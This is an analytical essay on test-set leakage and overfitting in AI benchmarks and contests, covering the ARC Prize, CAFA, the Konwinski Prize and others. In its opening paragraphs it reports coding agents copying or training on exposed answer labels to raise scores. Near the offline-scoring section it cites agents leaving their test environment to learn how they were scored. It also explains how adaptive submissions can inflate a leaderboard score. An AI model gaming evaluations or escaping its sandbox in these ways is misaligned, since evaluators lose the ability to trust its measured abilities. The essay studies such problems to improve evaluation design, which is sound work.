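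Overfitting can be much worse when agents can read the public labels. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) put these labels in the agents' working folder and had a simulated user repeatedly ask for a better score. In a small trial with two models, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public rows while accuracy on the private rows stayed near 81%. In a larger test on 34 tasks, an automatic judge found that agents had exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them. Stronger models exploited the labels more often. In one comparison, explicitly telling agents not to exploit the labels cut the share of runs in which they did from 100% to 8.3%.

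Bertran and colleagues found much the same when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Unlike the Kaggle contestants, these agents had the validation answers, not just scores. Their situation was closer to that of a contestant who had worked out labels with probe submissions.

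Small test sets are a problem even without exposed labels. Three recent examples stand out:

- In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent looked for a way to estimate a model's full benchmark score from 32 of its tasks. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models it used for validation fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent also had the six models' results, so it could fit them directly.
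- *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers four systems that improve programs by repeated mutation, tested on ten problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. For two of the systems, the public score rose and the private score fell on at least 30% of the problems scored. With only 30 combinations of system and problem, these shares are rough.
- *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for language-model agents in which several entries tied for the top public planning score of 72.73. Three of them scored 9, 18 and 26 points lower on the private tasks. Another entry had only 45.45 in public but 63.64 in private.

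The public scores in the last contest match the results of solving eight or five of eleven tasks. If the public set was that small, each task was worth about nine points, and the leaderboard could not show whether an agent was better or had solved one more task by luck.

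## The ARC Prize: one hidden set of 100 tasks reused for years

The ARC Prize, one of the best-known contests in AI, ran for years on a test set of only 100 tasks. It grew out of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for.

Each task is a puzzle that shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%, while the best program in the first contest scored 20%.

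### The same tasks in four contests

The original corpus had 800 published tasks and 100 hidden ones (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). The 2024 contest was a code competition in which each program ran for up to 12 hours without internet access, so contestants could learn about the hidden tasks only from their scores.

The organisers used the same 100 tasks in all four contests between 2020 and 2024, both for the running leaderboard and for the final scores. They had no separate private split for detecting entries that had adapted to the leaderboard.

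| Contest | Tasks behind the running scores | Tasks behind the final scores | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, 2020 | The original 100 | The same 100 | 20% |
| ARCathons, 2022 and 2023 | The same 100 | The same 100 | 33% (2023) |
| ARC Prize 2024 | The same 100 | The same 100 | 55.5% |
| ARC Prize 2025 | 120 semi-private | 120 private | 24.03% |
| ARC Prize 2026 | 120 semi-private | 120 private | 91.25% |

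In 2024, MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. The best score fell in 2025 because the puzzles were harder that year. The 2026 contest also used harder puzzles than the 2024 one.

In their 2024 report, the organisers wrote that they had given contestants on the order of 10,000 scores on the hidden tasks, and that each score could reveal "a tiny but non-zero amount of information" about those tasks. They called this a significant risk of overfitting. The true number may be higher, because contestants submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some may have failed to produce a score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of indirect leakage in its advice on organising contests in that field.

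### What 10,000 scores could reveal

A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. (Some ARC scores include half points, which would raise the limit to about 7.7 bits.) In total, 10,000 scores could carry about 66,600 bits. A list of which tasks an entry solves takes 100 bits, one per task, so in principle 16 scores would be enough. The answers to all 100 tasks would also fit in 10,000 scores if each were a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours, since one such grid takes about 332 bits and 100 take about 33,200.

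The real amount is much smaller, for several reasons:

- Most of the possible scores never occurred. No entry scored above 20 in 2020, which lowers the limit for that contest to about 4.4 bits per score.
- Entries resemble one another. If a team changes its program slightly and the score stays the same 80% of the time, rises by one 10% of the time and falls by one 10% of the time, each new score carries about 0.9 bits. If a contestant resubmits a program that somebody else has shared, the score carries nothing new.
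- No team sees all the scores. In 2024 the average team made about 12 entries, which at 0.9 bits each comes to about 11 bits.
- A score doesn't show which tasks an entry solved. An entry with 20 points could have solved any of about 5 × 10²⁰ different sets of tasks.

Blum and Hardt's majority vote doesn't work either, because it needs random predictions that are right about half the time, and a random grid is practically never right. But a contestant could adapt Hardt's method of choosing between two sets of predictions. Suppose two versions of a program each solve 40 of the hidden tasks, with 30 in common. For each task, a submission picks one version using a random-looking calculation on the task's grids, so the contestant can repeat each choice later without ever seeing the task.

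Such submissions score 40 on average. Combining 400 of them by Hardt's majority vote would produce a program that picks the right version almost every time and scores close to 50, although it would still solve only 40% of new tasks. Even 12 submissions would raise the score by three or four points. A team therefore needs only a few bits of information to inflate its score noticeably when each task is worth a whole point.

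### Differences of a few points

Even without any adaptation, 100 tasks measure ability only roughly. If an entry can solve half of all such tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The ARChitects' 53.5% is therefore compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 63%.

Comparing two entries on the same tasks is more precise, as with Baidu's similar variants. If MindsAI and the ARChitects differed on 20 tasks, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 points, so MindsAI's two-point lead is almost no evidence of which system would do better on new puzzles. The same is true of the three-point gap between third and fourth place (40% and 37%). The ARChitects' 13.5-point lead over the runner-up is much more likely to reflect a real difference between the systems.

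The organisers would need about 900 tasks for a lead of three percentage points to reach two standard errors, if the two entries get different results on a fifth of the tasks. They can't easily produce that many, because people have to invent each one and others have to check that it is solvable.

### Signs of overfitting

The best test is to run old winning programs on hidden tasks from which their developers got no feedback. The organisers had such tasks from mid-2024, when they created another 100 for testing commercial models. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports two winners' scores on these tasks. Icecuber, the 2020 winner, scored 17.0%, compared with 20% in the contest, and the ARChitects scored 56.0%, compared with 53.5%.

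These results show no sign of serious overfitting, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount. The difference between a system's scores on two separate sets of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5.5 points for Icecuber and 7 for the ARChitects, so an inflation of five points could easily be missed. The organisers also suspected that their sets differed in difficulty, which could hide a drop in score caused by overfitting or produce a drop without it.

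Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting on Kaggle, but their evidence came mainly from much larger test sets, so it offers limited reassurance about the ARC Prize. However, ARC contestants could not see even the test inputs, which made it harder for them to adapt to particular tasks.

Some systems did overfit to the published tasks, at least by the organisers' standard, which is a gap of more than 10 points between scores on published and hidden tasks. On their 2024 leaderboard for systems with internet access, an entry by Akyürek and colleagues scored 62.8% on the published evaluation tasks and 47.5% on the hidden ones. Part of that gap probably arose because the published tasks were easier, since four commercial models given a plain prompt also scored 3 to 7 points higher on them. The gap is unrelated to the 10,000 scores, which concerned only the hidden tasks.

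### Separate tasks for the leaderboard and the final ranking

The organisers replaced the puzzles in March 2025 with a new version, ARC-AGI-2, which has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The public set is open to everyone. The organisers use the unpublished semi-private set for the running leaderboard and send it to companies whose models they test. They keep the private set to themselves and use it for the final ranking. According to the change log on ARC Prize's page for the 2025 contest, they would report scores on the private set only once, after the contest closed. They also changed how Kaggle reported scores, to discourage contestants from mining the scores for information.

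The three sets had to be equally hard for their scores to be comparable. Chollet and colleagues describe how they arranged this:

1. They wrote more tasks than they needed and tested them on 407 paid volunteers, who made 13,405 attempts and solved 62% of them.
2. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts.
3. They removed tasks so similar that one program would probably solve both.
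4. They divided the rest so that the average human success rate differed by at most one percentage point between sets.

This makes the sets similarly hard for people, but one set may still be harder than another for a program. The organisers also tried to exclude tasks that a program could solve by testing huge numbers of simple rules. In 2020 no single entry had solved more than 20% of the hidden tasks, but together the entries had solved 49%, mostly by this kind of search.

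*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November and drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. A team from NVIDIA won with a score of 24.03%. An undated table of high scores on ARC Prize's site, apparently from the running leaderboard, allows a rough comparison with the final results.

| Team | High score in the undated table | Final private score |
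|---|---|---|
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All three scores fell, as expected when teams choose entries by their public scores. The largest drop, 5.4 points, is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond this selection effect. The teams may also have changed their entries after the table's date. Giotto.ai, which led the table with 27.08%, was not among the five prize winners.

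The organisers ran ARC-AGI-2 again from 25 March to 2 November 2026. Each submission ran once on all 240 hidden tasks (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026), but contestants saw only their semi-private score while the contest was open. The foundation released the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The 2026 contests, including a separate one on newer puzzles, drew 98,208 entries, almost ten times the number of scores that had worried the organisers in 2024. Under the new rules, the scores shown for these entries could not directly reveal anything about the private tasks.

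Small differences in score still matter because the threshold is fixed. An entry that would solve 83% of such puzzles in the long run would score above 85% on a set of 120 more than a quarter of the time. But the rise from 24% to 91% in one year is too large to be due to chance.

### Training on puzzles of the same kind

A system can also do well on hidden puzzles by training on an enormous number of similar ones. The foundation describes the method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer has a model invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the possible puzzles so densely that the hidden ones contain little that is new to the model.

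The organisers believe this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, though they can't tell whether developers did it on purpose. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

That is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles. It is not evidence that hidden tasks had leaked, because the tasks the organisers publish for training use the same colours. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't measure how much the familiarity helped. Training on the published puzzles, unlike training on the test questions, leaves the score a fair estimate of how the model would do on more ARC puzzles, but it weakens the claim that the puzzles measure how a system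 copes with something new.

The foundation responded by making hidden tasks differ more from published ones. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small games that have no instructions, and scores systems on how few moves they need compared with people. The designers rejected a game if it was too similar to an earlier one, which they tested by asking whether one program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The best commercial systems scored below 1% when the games came out. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

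### Sending hidden tasks to other companies

Contest entries run on Kaggle's machines without internet access, so the hidden tasks stay there. The organisers can't test a model like GPT-6 Astra that way because its owner doesn't share the program, so they have to send every task to the company's computers.

This exposes far more than a score does. Suppose each task has seven 15 × 15 grids, made up of three pairs and one test grid. Each grid takes about 750 bits, so 100 tasks take about 520,000 bits, roughly eight times the upper limit for all 10,000 scores. The company does not receive the correct answers, but its staff could work them out because the puzzles are easy for people.

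To limit the risk, the organisers never send the private set to a company, so the 2024 leaderboard for systems with internet access used only semi-private tasks. For the tasks they do send, ARC Prize's testing policy requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning that the company promises not to store them. The organisers also work with the providers to prevent accidental storage. They still describe the semi-private set as carrying some risk of leakage, since they can't inspect a company's systems to check whether it kept the promise.

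The private set can help show whether contest entries benefited from leaked tasks. Many contestants build on models that companies have released for download. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), for example, used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If such a model had learned the semi-private tasks, entries built on it should score lower in the final ranking than on the running leaderboard. Frieder's best public score on ARC-AGI-2 was 87.22%, and the four leading teams all scored above 85% on the private tasks. These may not be the same entries, but there is no sign of a large drop.

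The organisers can't apply this check to a model they reach over the internet without exposing the private tasks. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026), whose system scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks in February 2026, advises caution in interpreting such results. Chen's 91.25% later that year is indirect evidence in their favour, because it shows that a system can reach such scores on tasks the organisers had not sent to any company. A high semi-private score therefore does not in itself suggest a leak.

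## Contests scored on data collected after the deadline

The ARC organisers renewed their hidden tasks in 2025, but they must still trust the companies to which they send some of them. An organiser needs less trust if nobody has the answers when the contest closes. Sculley and colleagues argue that the main way to make a contest leak-proof is to test entries on data that did not exist when contestants trained their models. Their four examples, all Kaggle contests, fit that description to different degrees.

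| Contest | Task | Test questions at the deadline | Answers at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFA 5 | Predict what proteins do | Public | Not yet in the official databases |
| WSDM Cup | Predict which chatbot answer a person prefers | Did not exist | Did not exist |
| Konwinski Prize | Repair faults in software | Did not exist | Did not exist |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad | Solve mathematics problems | Written but secret | Known to the organisers |

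### Protein functions confirmed after the deadline

Biologists have held the CAFA contest (Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation) about every three years since 2010. It is much easier to read a protein's sequence than to find out what the protein does. The database UniProtKB contains more than 245 million proteins, and experts have annotated fewer than 571,000 of them by hand (Chervov, Vakhrushev et al., 2024, *ProtBoost*). Contestants receive sequences and predict the proteins' functions, choosing from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 40,000 terms.

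The fifth round took place on Kaggle in 2023, on a timetable that CAFA published on its website:

1. The organisers released the protein sequences on 17 April.
2. Contestants submitted predictions until 21 August.
3. The organisers waited while laboratories confirmed more functions by experiment and curators added them to the databases.
4. They planned to finish scoring around January 2024, using the proteins that had gained a confirmed function since the deadline.

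Chervov and colleagues, who came second, report 1,987 contestants in more than 1,600 teams. A group from Fudan University won. The organisers' analysis, *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026), found improvements in accuracy over all methods from earlier rounds.

Nobody could work out the final answers from Kaggle's scores, because even the organisers did not have those answers yet. But teams saw scores during the contest and used them to develop their entries. Chervov and colleagues list seven versions of their model, whose running score rose from 0.47 to 0.62. Their final score was 0.582, and the drop from 0.62 is about four times their lead over the third-placed team, which scored 0.573.

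The drop may come partly from the team adapting its model to the running scores and partly from the organisers scoring it on different proteins. The two figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Adapting to the running scores could not have raised the final score, but it could have misled the team about which version to submit.

### Functions that were already in print

Usually, a laboratory publishes an experiment that shows a function, and a curator later reads the paper and adds the function to the database. If the paper appears in July and the curator adds the entry in October, the discovery is already published at an August deadline, but the official answer does not exist yet.

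The teams in first and fourth place turned the text of papers that mention a protein into inputs for their models. Chervov and colleagues think this probably worked because knowledge often appears in the literature before curators record it.

Whether such inputs are legitimate depends on the intended use, as with the patient numbers in the KDD Cup. A curator updating the database also has the papers, so a model can legitimately use them for that task. But a biologist who wants to know the function of an unstudied protein has no papers, so the score is too high for that purpose. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues also evaluated the entries on a strict set of unpublished annotations, which is the right check for the biologist's case.

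### Correct predictions that nobody has confirmed yet

Laboratories confirm only some of a protein's functions in a few months, so a correct prediction can count as an error. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAFA*, describe this as the open world problem. It affects the ranking as well as the scores, because CAFA uses a version of the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

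Precision is the share of an entry's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of a protein's functions that the entry predicts. Suppose a protein has ten functions, and laboratories confirm four of them in time for scoring. One entry predicts ten functions and gets eight right, including those four. Another predicts only the four confirmed functions.

| Entry | F1 with all ten functions known | F1 with four confirmed |
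|---|---|---|
| Ten predictions, eight correct | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Four predictions, all correct | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The order reverses. The example is extreme, but it suggests that the design may favour entries that predict what laboratories are about to confirm, including entries that draw on the latest papers.

A longer wait reduces the problem. The organisers usually wait four to six months, but in CAFA 4 they waited five years, the longest of any round. Contestants had submitted their entries by 2020, so CAFA 5 opened and closed before the wait was over. *On the state of protein function prediction*, the report on CAFA 4, covers 46,205 proteins and 148 methods from 70 research groups.

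Phan and colleagues built a permanent version of the contest to avoid choosing between a short wait and a late result. Developers submit a finished program, which the server runs without internet access so that it cannot obtain later data. New annotations arrive about every eight weeks, and the server scores the stored predictions against all annotations added since. Developers get an early result that becomes more complete over time.

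The server began with three methods and four simple baselines. The trial used 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between the September 2025 and March 2026 releases. These are about 1.3% of the roughly 550,000 proteins in the reviewed part of UniProtKB, and they are not a random sample, because biologists chose which proteins to study.

Stored programs also go out of date. Two of the three methods were trained on annotations from November 2022, so their scores may reflect old training data as much as weak methods. Developers can submit a retrained version, which the server compares with the original.

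Phan and colleagues would also like the curators to hold back some new annotations so that the server could score a new method immediately. This would remove the delay but require secrecy again, because somebody would already have the answers.

Friedberg (2025) announced the latest round, CAFA 6, in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*, with $50,000 in prizes. Entries closed on 2 February 2026, according to CLIST's *Standings CAFA 6 Protein Function Prediction*, and a leaderboard again showed scores while the contest was open.

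### New votes on chatbot answers

CAFA can accept a file of predictions because the protein sequences are public. If the test inputs do not exist by the deadline, contestants have to submit a program that the organisers can run later.

In the WSDM Cup, named after a conference on web search and data mining, contestants built models to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person preferred. LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, gave them conversations in many languages in which visitors had made such comparisons. After the deadline, the organisers collected new conversations and votes and tested the entries on those.

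Nobody can look up a vote that a visitor has not yet cast, or work it out from earlier scores. Some questions recur word for word on Chatbot Arena, but this does not make the test unfair. A repeated question does not show what the next visitor will prefer, and questions would also recur if somebody used the model on the site.

New data does not protect a contest against processing flaws, because the new rows normally go through the same software as the old ones. If this software saved the preferred answer with an extra space at the end, a model could learn the pattern from the training votes and use it to predict votes that visitors cast months later. Likewise, the deleted pneumonia codes in the INFORMS contest would have given away the answers in the following year's hospital records if the organisers had prepared them in the same way.

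Such mistakes still happen in large contests. EEG2025, a contest on brain recordings, drew 1,183 teams and more than 8,000 submissions. Its organisers admitted that they had failed to randomise some samples. A jury reviewed the top entries and left the ranking of the leading teams unchanged, but the organisers revised the prizes.

### Programming tasks from the following months

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, used the same approach in a programming contest. The SWE-bench benchmark asks models to resolve real problem reports from public GitHub projects. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, objected that SWE-bench publishes its test set, so anyone can train on it. Even if the test set were private, most models would still have trained on the same GitHub projects. Konwinski offered $1 million to the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of a fresh version.

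The first round of the K Prize closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams. The organisers then froze the entries for about three months and built the test from issues that users reported after the deadline. Konwinski (2025) promised results for 11 June in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, but they came out on 23 July.

The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade from Brazil, received $50,000 for resolving 9 of the 120 issues, or 7.5%, according to ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*. At the time, the best score was 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an easier subset of SWE-bench, and 34% on the full set.

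With 120 issues, a result of 9 is compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 14%. Chance therefore cannot explain the distance from 75%, but several other things can:

- The models behind the 75% may have seen the SWE-bench tasks, or their developers may have adjusted them to the benchmark.
- The new issues may have been harder.
- The entries had to run offline with limited computing power, so teams could not use the largest commercial models. Konwinski said that big laboratories would have achieved different scores with theirs.

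TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports that Konwinski did not know whether contamination or the new issues caused the gap. Sayash Kapoor, who had written about leakage in science with Narayanan, told TechCrunch that researchers need new tests for existing benchmarks to find out. The most informative test would run the same system on both sets of issues. If the system solved far more of the old issues, and people found both sets equally hard, contamination would be the likely cause.

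The 7.5% is also a poor guide to current models. By September 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and the firm had stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores no longer separated them. A fresh set of issues would be more useful now than in 2025, because it could show how much of that 97% holds up on new issues.

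### Running entries offline

The WSDM Cup and the Konwinski Prize were both code competitions, in which Kaggle runs the entries without network access. When the test data is collected after the deadline, nobody can get the answers before the entries are final. Running the entries offline then prevents them from retrieving the answers while Kaggle scores them.

Running entries offline matters most when the answers are published elsewhere. By the time Kaggle tested the programming entries, the developers of a GitHub project might have published a fix for a bug. A program with internet access could have copied the fix, much as the Flickr team looked up friendships. An offline program has only what its author included before the deadline.

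Running the code offline also helps in contests whose test data is older. Contestants cannot read the hidden questions, label them by hand or train on them before submitting. It does less against other leaks:

- Each public score still carries information about the hidden answers, if the organisers have them.
- A program can contain answers that its author obtained in advance, as BestPetting's did.
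- A program can look for traces such as file order while it runs.

Sculley and colleagues overstate the case when they write that platforms can guarantee that no hidden test data leaks by evaluating every model securely offline. That guarantee assumes that the offline system has no weaknesses. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had gone outside their test environment in July, apparently to learn how they were scored, so organisers cannot assume that a scoring system is isolated.

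Offline contests also exclude models offered only over the internet. Konwinski liked this because it "levels the playing field" for people with small, open models. The winning score therefore measures what people can achieve with a fixed amount of hardware, and the best existing system may not have taken part.

### Newly written mathematics problems

The AI Mathematical Olympiad is a series of contests for programs that solve problems at the level of national mathematics olympiads. Old olympiad problems are unsuitable because their solutions are widely available online and the contestants' models have probably trained on them. An international team of mathematicians therefore wrote new problems for the contest.

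The problems and answers exist before the contest opens, so this design depends on secrecy. It prevents contamination as long as nobody on the team leaks a problem and no problem is too similar to an old one. Sculley and colleagues want test questions that are not "too close" to anything the model has seen, but do not say how to measure closeness. The ARC organisers faced the same question when they had to decide whether two puzzles were variants of each other.

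Information about newly written problems can still leak through the scores, so the organisers need a separate set for the final ranking, like the one ARC introduced in 2025.

The third Progress Prize was open in December 2025. The public score on 1 December was 38 out of 50, according to a post in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a forum thread among users of the proof checker Lean. First place was worth about $270,000, and a score of 47 was worth about $1.59 million. The post's writer suspected that the last five to ten problems might be very hard.

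A score of 38 out of 50 has a standard error of about three problems. An entry that could solve 88% of such problems would score at least 47 out of 50 only about a seventh of the time, whereas one that could solve 94% would do so more than half the time. With so few problems, luck has a large effect on whether an entry reaches the threshold, and a lot of money depends on that. More problems would reduce the effect of luck, but each one takes expert work, and the organisers can use it as a secret problem only once.

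*MathArena* (2025) tests language models on problems from human competitions as soon as the problems are released. The competitions have already checked the problems, and anyone can read them and repeat the test. The method works for models finished before the competition, but a later model's training data may include the problems.

### Comparing one round with the next

When every round has a new test, a higher score may come from a better method or an easier test. Suppose the winner of one programming round resolves 10% of 120 issues and the next winner resolves 14% of another 120. The difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the four-point gain is weak evidence of progress. A larger test would shrink this error but would not show whether the new issues were easier.

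CAFA deals with the problem by entering methods from earlier rounds again, so old and new methods predict the same proteins and a change in difficulty affects them all. The report on the fourth round compares methods from the second, third and fourth rounds and finds that predictions clearly improved, although several of the older methods still ranked in the top ten in many of the evaluations.

Old methods can be tested on new data only if their programs still run. Phan and colleagues write that many CAFA methods are difficult to install or exist only as a website, and that the organisers did not publicly archive most of the data from before the scoring step. Their server stores each method with the software it needs, which should allow later researchers to repeat the comparison. A contest that collects only predictions does not allow this, because a file of predictions for old proteins contains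 none for new ones.

### Whether a published test has already leaked

The argument that Sculley and colleagues make for treating any published or transmitted test as leaked has three steps:

1. People want to know whether a language model can handle a problem that is new to it. Once the model has met the problem, the test no longer measures this.
2. Developers train on so much text that outsiders cannot establish what a model has met, and keeping a hidden test from all of them requires every researcher who handles it to make no mistakes.
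3. A test that anyone can repeat must be public, and a public test can end up in training data. If researchers have to choose between a result that others can reproduce and one that contamination cannot spoil, they should choose the second.

On this view, the field should stop relying on fixed tests and use a steady supply of new ones. A contest lets thousands of teams attempt the same new task at once, so the task is equally new to all of them. The results show the state of the field on that date.

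Everyone who wrote the paper did so while working at Kaggle, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The paper recommends established contest platforms as the source of new tests. It states that Google owns Kaggle but does not discuss the fact that Google also develops models that take these tests. The argument about contamination does not depend on who makes it, and the paper openly describes leaks in Kaggle's own contests, but its replies to objections need more scrutiny.

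One objection is that a deadline shuts out good methods that arrive later. The paper answers that combining submissions never gave a result much better than the top entry, so contests extract nearly all the signal in the data, but it gives no figures. The finding also concerns only the ideas that contestants had at the time, and a method from the following year could still do better. With a fixed public benchmark, the inventor of such a method could show this the same day.

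Fixed public benchmarks have other advantages. Thousands of people can inspect the questions and find wrong answers, ambiguous wording or a telltale file date, but only the organisers can check a hidden test. Researchers with little money can use a benchmark without waiting for a contest. Years of reuse also did less harm than many people had feared, since models ranked in almost the same order on the new ImageNet images. Sculley and colleagues accept that evidence, but it comes from models that mostly learned from a known training set, whereas language models may have learned the test itself.

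The damage from contamination varies even among language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared four and found that it ranged from slight to severe. Treating all public tests as leaked is a safe rule, but it discards results that contamination has hardly affected. Readers cannot identify those results without a similar study.

Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models keep to a source text, publishes half its questions and hides the rest. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. LiveBench, a general test of language models, adds questions from recent sources and keeps the newest ones private. Sculley and colleagues regard this as a partial solution because LiveBench's sources are already online when the test begins.

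Secrecy and reproducibility conflict less when entries are frozen. Once the Konwinski Prize had its results, its organisers could publish the 120 issues without affecting the results. Anyone with the winning program and similar hardware could then repeat the test. The program could not have learned from the issues, because its author finished it before they existed. Only models trained after publication would need a new test.

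Scoring a contest on data collected after the deadline requires a supply of new questions, which few fields have. GitHub users report bugs and biologists publish experiments whether or not anyone is running a contest, but somebody has to write every new olympiad problem.
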